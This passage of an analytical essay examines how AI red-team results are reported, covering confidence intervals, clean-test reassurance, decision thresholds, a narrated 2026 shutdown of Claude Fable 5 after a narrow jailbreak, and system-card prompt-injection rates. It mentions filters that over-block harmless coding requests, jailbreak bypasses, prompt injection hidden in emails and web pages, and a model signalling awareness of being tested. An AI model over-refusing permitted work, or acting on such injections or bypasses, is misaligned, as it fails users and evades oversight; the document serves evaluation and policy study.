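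The case for ranges is strong, but readers may not notice how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. This made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. A release board might react the same way to 2.8–5.2% for Model A and 0.6–7.4% for Model B. If the board's limit is 5%, both reports should add, "This test is too small to show whether the model meets the limit," because both ranges extend above 5%, though Model A's does so only slightly.

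The best format is probably an estimate followed by a range in brackets. In the third experiment, a range lowered trust in the number only when it had no central estimate. The first experiment's wording is not a good model because it labelled the ends of a 95% confidence interval "minimum" and "maximum". The true value can lie outside such an interval, and readers who thought it couldn't may have trusted the number too much.

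More trust is not always better. As van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge, readers should rely less on a rate that is very uncertain. A red-team report should help readers form beliefs that match the evidence, and none of these trust scores measures that match.

### What readers take the 95% to mean

A reader who sees "95% confidence interval: 0.6% to 7.4%" will probably conclude that the true rate has a 95% chance of being in that range. Strictly, the 95% is how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate over many tests. The mistake is often harmless, because a Bayesian interval does mean what readers expect and often has similar limits.

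A more dangerous mistake is to think that the range covers every attacker, including one who keeps reusing Model B's bad prompts. This mistake is also about the reference class, and a more precise interval would not correct it.

People may also read a range in the way that suits them. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's views on climate change or American gun laws influenced which values within a range they thought most likely. A board that wants to release Model B could focus on 0.6%, while a critic could focus on 7.4%.

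The report can make both readings less likely by explaining the range in words: "Our best estimate is that 4% of attempts with prompts like these would succeed. Rates from about 0.6% to 7.4% are also compatible with the test results, but rates near the ends fit less well. The range does not apply to an attacker who reuses the prompts that work best."

### When a test finds nothing

A normal cervical smear result is closely comparable to "no vulnerabilities found", because both mean that a search did not find a problem. French, Maissi and Marteau (2004), in *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results*, surveyed 226 women in Sheffield, England, who had recently received a letter with a normal result. The letter warned that the test "is not infallible" and advised women to contact their doctor if they had worrying symptoms.

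In a study by French and colleagues, about 68% of the women correctly understood that they were unlikely or very unlikely to have cervical cancer, but 23% thought they definitely did not have it, despite the warning in the letter. The study covered only one version of the letter, so we can't tell whether a better warning would have helped. Still, a red team that adds "testing cannot find every flaw" to a clean result should expect some readers to conclude that there are no flaws.

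*Improving the Quality of the Written Information Sent to Women* (Goldsmith, Bankhead and Austoker, 2006) provides guidelines for the National Health Service's screening letters. It recommends explaining that a normal result means "low risk rather than no risk", but classes this advice as "suggestive", with weaker support than its firm recommendations.

A red team should not copy the phrase "low risk" from cervical screening results. Cervical cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so the risk after a normal result is low. But universal jailbreaks are common, so a model can still be more likely than not to have one after a clean test.

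It is better to give the size of the test and the attack success rate it could have missed. A report on Claude Opus 5 in a browser could read: "No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. This result is still compatible with success in up to about 23 of every 1,000 similar scenarios. A more skilled attacker could do better." The figure of 23 in 1,000 comes from the rule of three.

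French and colleagues also surveyed 180 women whose smear test had not produced a usable result, for example because the sample contained too few cells. They were told by letter that there was "no reason to be worried", but they were more anxious and far more concerned than the women with normal results. Women who correctly understood that the test had given no information about their health were especially concerned. Of the 176 women still living in the area three months later, 34 had not returned for a repeat test, and they had been more anxious on average than those who had returned.

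Goldsmith and colleagues advise leaving phrases such as "not to worry" out of these letters. They recommend explaining why the result is missing and how to arrange another test.

Red-team tests can also be inconclusive, as one by Apollo Research was when GPT-6 Astra often mentioned being tested. Listing that test under "no problems found" in a summary would falsely reassure readers. A separate heading, "Tests that gave no clear answer", would prevent this. The red team should explain there what went wrong and when it will try again. Some readers will worry, but that is reasonable if the board still needs the answer before it can approve the model.

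### From patients and motorists to release boards

Participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public, students and patients. Release boards and ministers may be better with numbers, and they usually have staff who can ask the testers questions. But expertise does not fully prevent these mistakes. Robert Mureau of the Dutch meteorological institute told Gigerenzer and colleagues that the institute sometimes asked people, including meteorologists, what rain probabilities meant, and that the confusion was "striking". The institute had added to the confusion by explaining a 30–70% chance on its website partly as rain "in some places".

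Senior officials may also see only someone else's summary. An Italian meteorologist told the researchers that journalists in Italy turn percentages into a forecast of rain or no rain. A red team should expect its results to be simplified in the same way, so the first sentence of its report should be accurate even if copied alone. It should include the rate, what the rate is a share of, and the number of attempts.

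The evidence on reference classes probably applies best to red-team results. Most officials have seen far fewer attack success rates than New Yorkers have seen rain forecasts, and the press has already confused attempts with goals. The seat-belt experiment applies less well, because the participants were thinking partly about their own comfort and safety. Their views on compulsory protection are closer to a regulator's decision, and support for it was also higher among those who read the risk stated over many trips.

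The findings on trust are the least certain to apply to red-team results, because the figures in those experiments came from official reports and government statisticians, who were not selling a product. If a developer tests its own model and reports a range, some readers could see the range as honest and others as an excuse. An outside tester's position is closer to that of the statisticians.

Before sending the report, a red team can test a draft on ten people with jobs like those of the intended readers. It could ask them how many of 1,000 attackers would succeed if each had 100 attempts, and whether the clean results mean that the model has no flaws. If 23% of such readers would wrongly answer yes to the second question, as with the smear-test letter, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the ten will do so.

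## Which error costs more: false alarm or false reassurance

A release board can understand a red-team report perfectly and still make the wrong decision, either by holding back a model that would have done no harm or by releasing one that helps criminals. People who work on jailbreaks disagree about which error deserves more attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry mainly that developers play down jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic drafted its severity scale after the US government acted on a jailbreak report that the company considered minor. Decision theory shows how the relative severity of the two errors should affect the decision, but not which error is worse in a particular case.

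### When to act

Suppose a minister has to decide whether to take a model offline. Let p be the probability that the model will lead to serious harm if it stays available. C_miss is the cost of leaving a harmful model in use, and C_alarm is the cost of stopping a harmless one. On average, leaving the model in use costs p × C_miss, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × C_alarm. Stopping is the cheaper choice when:

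p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. It changes quickly with the ratio of the two costs:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a needless stop | Stop when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

A minister with a 5% threshold will stop many harmless models. Out of ten models that each have a 10% chance of causing serious harm, about nine would have caused none. Stopping all ten is still right, because nine needless stops are together less than half as bad as missing the one harmful model. The nine stops also aren't false alarms in the sense used so far, since the minister's estimate of the risk matched the evidence.

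The p in this rule is the chance of serious harm, not the attack success rate, because that chance also depends on how many people try a jailbreak and what they gain from it.

C_miss should include only the harm that a stop would prevent. If attackers could get nine-tenths of the same help from other models, stopping this one would prevent only a tenth of the harm, so the ratio would fall from 20 to 2 and the threshold would rise from 5% to 33%. If they could get all of it elsewhere, stopping this one would not be justified at any probability.

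Cheaper measures are worthwhile at lower probabilities of harm. If stopping the model is worthwhile above a probability of about 5%, then extra monitoring that costs a tenth as much and prevents half as much harm is worthwhile above about 1%. A minister who thinks the probability is 3% should therefore add monitoring but leave the model online.

### Who should supply the costs

A red team knows more than a minister about how a model fails, but usually less about which hospitals depend on it or what an attack on a bank would cost. The testers should therefore report the probability of harm and let the minister weigh the consequences. Suppose they estimate a 10% chance of serious harm. A tester who thinks missing a real danger is five times as bad as stopping the model needlessly would call that risk acceptable, while a minister who thinks it is 20 times as bad would stop the model. If the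 testers report only that the risk is "acceptable", the minister won't know that they weighed the two errors differently.

The minister's threshold already allows for the great harm of a miss, so testers don't need to round a probability up to be safe. If they raise an estimate of 2% to 6%, a minister with a 5% threshold will stop the model, which at 2% does more than twice as much harm on average as leaving it online. Treating the upper end of a range as the estimate has the same effect. The range is useful for showing whether more testing could change the decision. With a threshold of 5%, a range of 1% to 3% supports leaving the model online, while a range of 1% to 15% is a reason to test further if there is time.

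Testers who have watched a model do something alarming may reasonably want to give advice as well. They can make their assumptions clear by stating how many times worse a miss must be than a needless stop for stopping to be worthwhile. That threshold is (1 − p)/p, so for a probability p of 10%, the report could read: "We would stop the model if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless stop."

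### Do false alarms dull later responses?

A needless stop does further harm if it makes people take the next warning less seriously. Most research on this "cry wolf" effect concerns weather, where a false alarm is a warning that wasn't followed by the predicted event, such as a tornado or frost, even if the forecast was reasonable.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They tested whether tornadoes killed or injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false, after accounting for each tornado's other characteristics. A rise of one standard deviation in that share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. This is serious evidence because it concerns real casualties. But the researchers compared places and did not observe anyone ignoring a warning,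 so other differences between the places could explain part of the result.

Survey results are more mixed. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false warnings were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet residents had little idea how often their local warnings were false, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to distrust. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that neither the number of warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether people would take shelter. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to shelter, though the study relied on people's own accounts of what they do.

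*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms, recommending salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were either very common or very rare. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms had no significant effect. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led participants to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

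The cry wolf effect probably exists when most warnings are false, but the evidence doesn't support raising the threshold for issuing warnings to avoid a few false alarms. Giving the probability with each warning looks more useful. A minister who has read "a 10% chance of serious harm" has less reason to distrust the testers when no harm follows than one who read only "dangerous". The research applies less directly to ministers than to the public, since ministers receive few warnings of this kind and can question whoever sends them.

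### L'Aquila: reassurance meant to prevent panic

In early 2009, months of small tremors worried people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method seismologists did not accept. On 31 March, the national Civil Protection Department brought a group of experts to the city, largely to calm the public. At their meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake was unlikely in the near future but nobody could rule it out.

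The public heard a simpler message. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that some victims would normally have slept outdoors after a strong tremor but stayed inside because of the official reassurance.

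In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors argued that the experts had assessed the risk poorly and reassured the public, though foreign newspapers often described the sentences as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists but upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, the official who had given the public reassurance, and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

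The officials may have been right not to evacuate the city. In *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) weighed costs against probabilities and concluded that an evacuation would not have been worth its cost. But a night in the car is a small burden for a family compared with a death, so it can be sensible even when the probability of a deadly earthquake is far too low to justify evacuating a city. By announcing that there was no danger, De Bernardinis in effect made one decision for everyone. In *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan (2013) concludes that scientific advisers should describe the hazard and let civil authorities weigh protection against the cost of false alarms.

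### What Anthropic reported before launching Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. The safety of the public product, Fable, depended on filters that pass risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because of these filters, Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's system card.

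At launch, the company announced that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks in a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find. SecurityBrief Asia reported that they found no universal jailbreaks. The system card gives more detail. According to SC Media, the bounty involved about 100,000 attempts, and participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks. In a separate test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again when blocked. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks in that test were simple.

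These results support a weaker conclusion than they first appear to. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, so by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that similar testers would need at least about 330 hours on average to find one. After release, 1,000 curious people could put in three times that much in an hour. The testers also found two narrow jailbreaks. At that rate, another 1,000 hours of similar testing would have an 86% chance of producing at least one more. Anyone who had read the full result should have expected an outsider to find a narrow jailbreak soon after launch.

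### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers found one within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

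There are conflicting accounts of what happened that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. The letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

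The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who later criticised the blackmail study, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem.

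Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter and government researchers tested the safeguards, and Fable returned the next day.

### Reasons and interests

The government's case depended on the Mythos abilities behind Fable's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises Sacks's argument that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so a way past the barrier between Fable and Mythos's abilities was serious almost by definition. Bessent was particularly concerned that attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. Officials told Axios that no other model posed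 the same threat because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. They also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had known when it released the model that a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

Some officials already distrusted the company. Herrera and Nolan cite *Washington Post* reporting that Anthropic had expanded access to Mythos beyond an approved list to include a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. How they came to suspect this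 is unclear, and Anthropic says officials did not raise it in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The administration would have faced severe criticism if it had ignored the warning and an attack had followed. It was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, so it had less reason to trust Anthropic's assurances. Sacks denied that the dispute influenced the decision.

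Of those involved, Amazon has explained its reasons least. It said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Politico's source said that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model, but Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, considers it unclear whether Amazon ran the tests for that purpose or on its own initiative. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all leading models. If that was his main concern, stopping one developer's models did not address it.

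Amazon had reasons both to raise the alarm and to stay quiet. It makes models that compete with Anthropic's, and it sells computing to businesses and governments that an attack could harm. But according to GeekWire, it had also invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. That makes it unlikely that Amazon raised the alarm just to hurt a rival. Herrera and Nolan found no clear evidence that Jassy expected his call to lead to export controls.

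Anthropic gave its reasons the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the bypass was narrow, the flaws it revealed were minor and already known, and public models such as GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass. The company supported government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. That argument is sound if any jailbreak triggers a stop, because every leading model has some, but it doesn't apply to a rule based on the probability of harm, since most narrow jailbreaks would fall below the threshold.

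Anthropic had the most to gain from a low estimate of the risk. It had recently raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, had filed to go public, and was competing with OpenAI and Google for customers.

Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which nearly 80 security specialists backed Anthropic. They wrote that the models were good but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Most of the signatories had not seen Amazon's report, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read the report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that Amazon's researchers had made legitimate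 defensive requests, and that blocking such requests would make the model worse at protecting software.

### What each side left out

To estimate the probability of harm, a minister would have needed to know how serious the bypass was, how many kinds of attack it enabled, how often it worked, and whether other models could do the same. Amazon has not published its report, so the first column below relies on Moussouris and Anthropic.

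| | Amazon's report | Government's letter and public statements | Anthropic, 12 June | Anthropic, 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Several flaws found, and code exploiting one | A national security threat, without details | Minor, known flaws; no mention of the exploit code | Exploit code disclosed; the work called routine defence |
| Breadth | No other kind of attack described | Not given | "Narrow" | One behaviour that the filters block as a precaution |
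| Reliability | No success rate made public | Not given | Not given | Over 99% now blocked; no earlier rate |
| Comparison models | Anthropic's own | None at Mythos's level | GPT-5.5 and unnamed others | Eight named models |

In its first statement, Anthropic said that Fable had found a few known flaws, but left out the detail most likely to worry officials, that the model had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June, it added that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. That is strong evidence that this particular output gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's case would have been easier to check and more convincing if it had published both facts on 12 June.

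Nobody has published how often the bypass worked before the fix. Moussouris writes that Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to get from the model's answers to their final results, which suggests the bypass took some effort to use. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts behind the 99% figure or say how well the new filter stops variations on the technique. Even if under 1% of attempts get through, an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. The percentage matters less than whether what gets through is detailed enough to help an attacker, and Anthropic says it may not be.

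The government and Anthropic were also comparing different things. Officials compared Mythos with other models and found it more capable. Anthropic compared what Amazon had got out of Fable with what other models could produce, and found no difference. Both can be right, so someone needed to test whether the same bypass would let an attacker use Mythos's abilities on harder targets. Amazon's test could not settle this because it used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, which weaker models might also find. Anthropic later wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but gave no figures from tests on harder targets.

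### False alarm or reasonable caution?

On the public evidence, officials overestimated how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon had shown one narrow bypass, and much weaker models could produce the same results. Treating this as access to a cyberweapon went beyond what the report supported, so in that sense it was a false alarm.

A short stop could still have been reasonable. On the Friday, officials had a warning from a credible company with a large stake in Anthropic's success, the developer's own statements that the underlying model was dangerous, and an unchecked claim about rival models. Suppose they put the chance of serious harm at 10% and thought a miss 20 times as bad as a needless stop. Under the rule, they should then have stopped. But if rival models already gave attackers nine-tenths of the help Fable did, the threshold would rise to 33%, and they should have left Fable online.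 The decision therefore depended heavily on the comparison with other models, which government testers could probably have made in a few days by repeating Amazon's test on GPT-5.5.

Anthropic could have made that easier by voluntarily pausing Fable over the weekend. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denies that there was a jailbreak but still thinks the company should have taken the model down. Those views are consistent, because a government needs to be able to order an emergency stop before anyone has established the facts, though it also needs to give reasons soon afterwards. The letter of 12 June contained no specific reasons.

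Keeping the models offline for 18 days is much harder to justify. Each additional day was justified only if the probability of harm was still above the threshold, and the evidence published after 12 June mostly pointed to a lower probability. Officials may have had secret evidence, for example about Chinese access to Mythos. But unauthorised access to Mythos would have been a reason to withdraw Fable from the public only if the jailbreak also gave people Mythos's abilities.

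The retest does little to justify the long suspension. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already strong, the new filter can't be the main reason it became safe to restore the model. Negotiation seems to have mattered at least as much. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity in his letter lifting the controls (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*).

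The stop did harm beyond Anthropic's lost sales. A British member of parliament said that hospitals had been piloting Fable when it went offline, and French politicians called for AI that no foreign government could switch off. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quoted a Deutsche Bank analyst who thought lasting restrictions would be bad for American technology companies in general. Security teams also lost a tool for fixing software, which may have increased the risk of attacks.

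Some of these harms outlasted the stop. Anthropic says the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris objects that such "trigger-happy guardrails" leave flaws in place for attackers to find. Anthropic has since relaxed its policy. According to its system card, the later Fable 5.1 allows some searching for vulnerabilities, although its safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's. This suggests that the company now considers some of that work safe enough to allow, but that is the developer's own judgement, and it came too late to help officials in June.

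The effect on later warnings may differ from the one in the tornado studies. Officials did not become less responsive after June, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The greater danger is that people will stop giving warnings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. If a report of one narrow jailbreak can take a product offline for weeks, developers and their partners have a reason to keep the next jailbreak private, and officials could be falsely reassured because nobody told them about it.

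## What developers' reports and official guidance contain now

Developers publish most of their red-team results in system cards. The cards from Anthropic and OpenAI mix the statistical and severity views. Their detailed sections give attack success rates, mostly without confidence intervals, and their summaries give judgements such as "low" risk. Anthropic also gives rates for up to 200 attempts, which is part of the information needed on the forecasting view. Estimates of the effort needed to break a model, which matters most on the security view, come mainly from outside testers such as FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute.

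### Four developers on prompt injection

In spring 2026 VentureBeat compared what four developers disclose about prompt injection. The Anthropic column below comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, and the other columns come from VentureBeat. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, LlamaFirewall |
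|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Successful attacks, as a share of attempts or of scenarios | A robustness score (higher is better) | No figure | Successful attacks on a public benchmark |
| Number of attempts | 1 to 200, depending on the test | One score only | No figure | One rate only |
| Safeguards | Rates with and without | One score only | No figure | Rates with and without |
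| Attacker | Adapts to the model in most tests | Uses known attacks | No figure | Uses the benchmark's attacks |
| Settings tested | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Connectors to outside services | None | Simulated office and online tasks |

A buyer cannot rank the four from this information. Meta's figures, 17.6% without protection and 1.75% with it, are for a set of filters that customers can put around a model, not for a particular model. Google claimed that Gemini 3 had "increased resistance" to prompt injection but gave no rate. The Gemini 3 Pro rates quoted earlier came from a chart published by Anthropic, a competitor.

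OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for an earlier model to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteenfold. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI did not describe the drop as a regression. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in the summary of its card that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings.

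In August 2026, OpenAI added new results to the card for GPT-5.6, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that a user typed in directly, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material such as emails and web pages. A company whose assistant reads incoming email needs the second figure, which is about 75 times the first. It also needs a rate for repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and succeed 3.77% of the time on average, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds could be as high as 32%. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had also used to train the model's defences, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more than 0.05% of the time.

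Anthropic prints no confidence intervals in its prompt-injection tables. It bolds the best score in each column and warns in the captions that the bolding ignores the margin of error.

### Claude Opus 4.6: 0% or 78.6%

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports the results of attacks by Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan. The attacks never succeeded in coding tasks. When the model operated a computer, they achieved 78.6% of their goals within 200 attempts without safeguards, and 57.1% with safeguards.

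VentureBeat treated the two results as the same attack moved from one setting to another. But Anthropic had used a stronger version of Shade for computer use, because the original had stopped working on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. The card also gives results for the original attacker:

| Opus 4.6, extended thinking on, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% |
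| Computer use, original attacker | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | 17.8% | 78.6% |

The contrast between graphical interfaces and coding tools is not evidence that graphical interfaces are far more dangerous. Both settings looked perfectly safe with the original attacker.

The reported attack success rate for coding also rose from February's zero. By May, Shade could no longer find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker on 40 coding scenarios. On those same scenarios, it succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of cases within 200 attempts, with thinking on and safeguards off. Anthropic warns against comparing this result with earlier cards, and the rise is not evidence that Opus 4.8 is weaker than Opus 4.6. But the February result would have falsely reassured a buyer who took it as a promise about coding agents in general.

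The computer-use percentages are also less precise than they look. They correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card lists 14 test cases for computer use. The exact 95% intervals are 49% to 95% without safeguards and 29% to 82% with them. If the safeguards protected three scenarios and exposed no new ones, the difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in the single-attempt rate from 17.8% to 9.7% is better evidence that the safeguards helped.

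In the same test of Opus 4.8, the success rate within 200 attempts rose from 50.0% to 57.1% when Anthropic turned the safeguards on. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the whole increase came from one scenario, where the attacker went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. From the percentages alone, a reader could conclude that the safeguards helped the attacker. If the table had also given the counts, 7 of 14 scenarios and 8 of 14, the footnote would have been almost unnecessary.

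Anthropic expects lower rates in real use than in the Opus 4.6 computer-use test, as it does with its later Opus 5 tests, but it does not estimate how much lower.

### Claude Opus 4.8: 31.5% or 0.5%

Professional red-teamers wrote attacks for 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic made ten attempts at each. The results for Opus 4.8 with thinking on allow four accurate summaries:

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
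|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of scenarios with at least one success | 62.8% | 3.9% |

VentureBeat led with the 31.5% figure, which it made clear was the rate before safeguards. It argued that Anthropic deserved credit for publishing the figure because no rival had published a comparable one. But a reader who remembers only "hijacked 31.5% of the time" will be falsely alarmed about Anthropic's own browser products, which include the safeguards.

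The 0.5% can also understate the risk, because an attacker who can make ten attempts should expect to succeed in 3.9% of scenarios. That 3.9% is based on only five scenarios, and its exact interval runs from about 1% to 9%. VentureBeat also points out that customers who build their own agents on the model through Anthropic's API do not get these safeguards by default. The relevant rates for those customers are in the column without safeguards, so a report should state which products each rate applies to.

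The browser test may also overstate how much Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7, against which 40.0% of attempts succeeded. But the red-teamers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the other models. Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. In the computer-use test, where the attacks had not been developed against Opus 4.7, 7.14% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7.

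### Judgements in the summary

Senior readers may read only a card's summary, which often gives severity judgements instead of rates. In the summary of its September 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1. This finding covers only the highest severity grade, so testers may have found less severe jailbreaks. The summary also omits how long they searched.

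OpenAI used more cautious wording before it released GPT-6 Astra, writing that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human help. The same test results can fit either "we found no evidence of it" or "we cannot rule it out", but a minister would probably react very differently to the two.

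Neither wording specifies what result would have changed the developer's mind. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. In one exercise, expert graders gave no team's plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Anthropic had named a limit beforehand, readers could check the judgement and see how close the next model comes to that limit.

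A summary can also play down results that the system card reports in full. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that Anthropic quietly reported weaker protection against prompt injection under a reassuring headline. It finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

### How the UK AI Security Institute stated its conditions

On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute therefore wrote that the models had succeeded in "every completed run". The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

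The UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so nobody had to jailbreak the models. In the introduction to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the testers warn that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". They repeat the warning in the abstract of the full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so anyone who copies only the abstract will also copy the most important condition.

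Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two more conditions, both of which made the task easier. The simulated company had no security team to notice the attack, and a setup error gave the model a head start. However, the institute had not deliberately planted a way in, which made the task harder.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, leaves out the disabled safeguards, though the article's summary mentions them. The five hours refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

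Even after 12 successes in 12 runs, the model could fail in up to 22% of further runs on the same network, by the exact version of the rule of three. The result gives much less information about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. To judge the danger from the public version, a minister would also need to know how hard it is to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

In an earlier report on an easier network, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of 32 steps on average. A graph showed the range from the worst run to the best. Such a range differs from a confidence interval because it tends to widen with more runs, while a confidence interval narrows.

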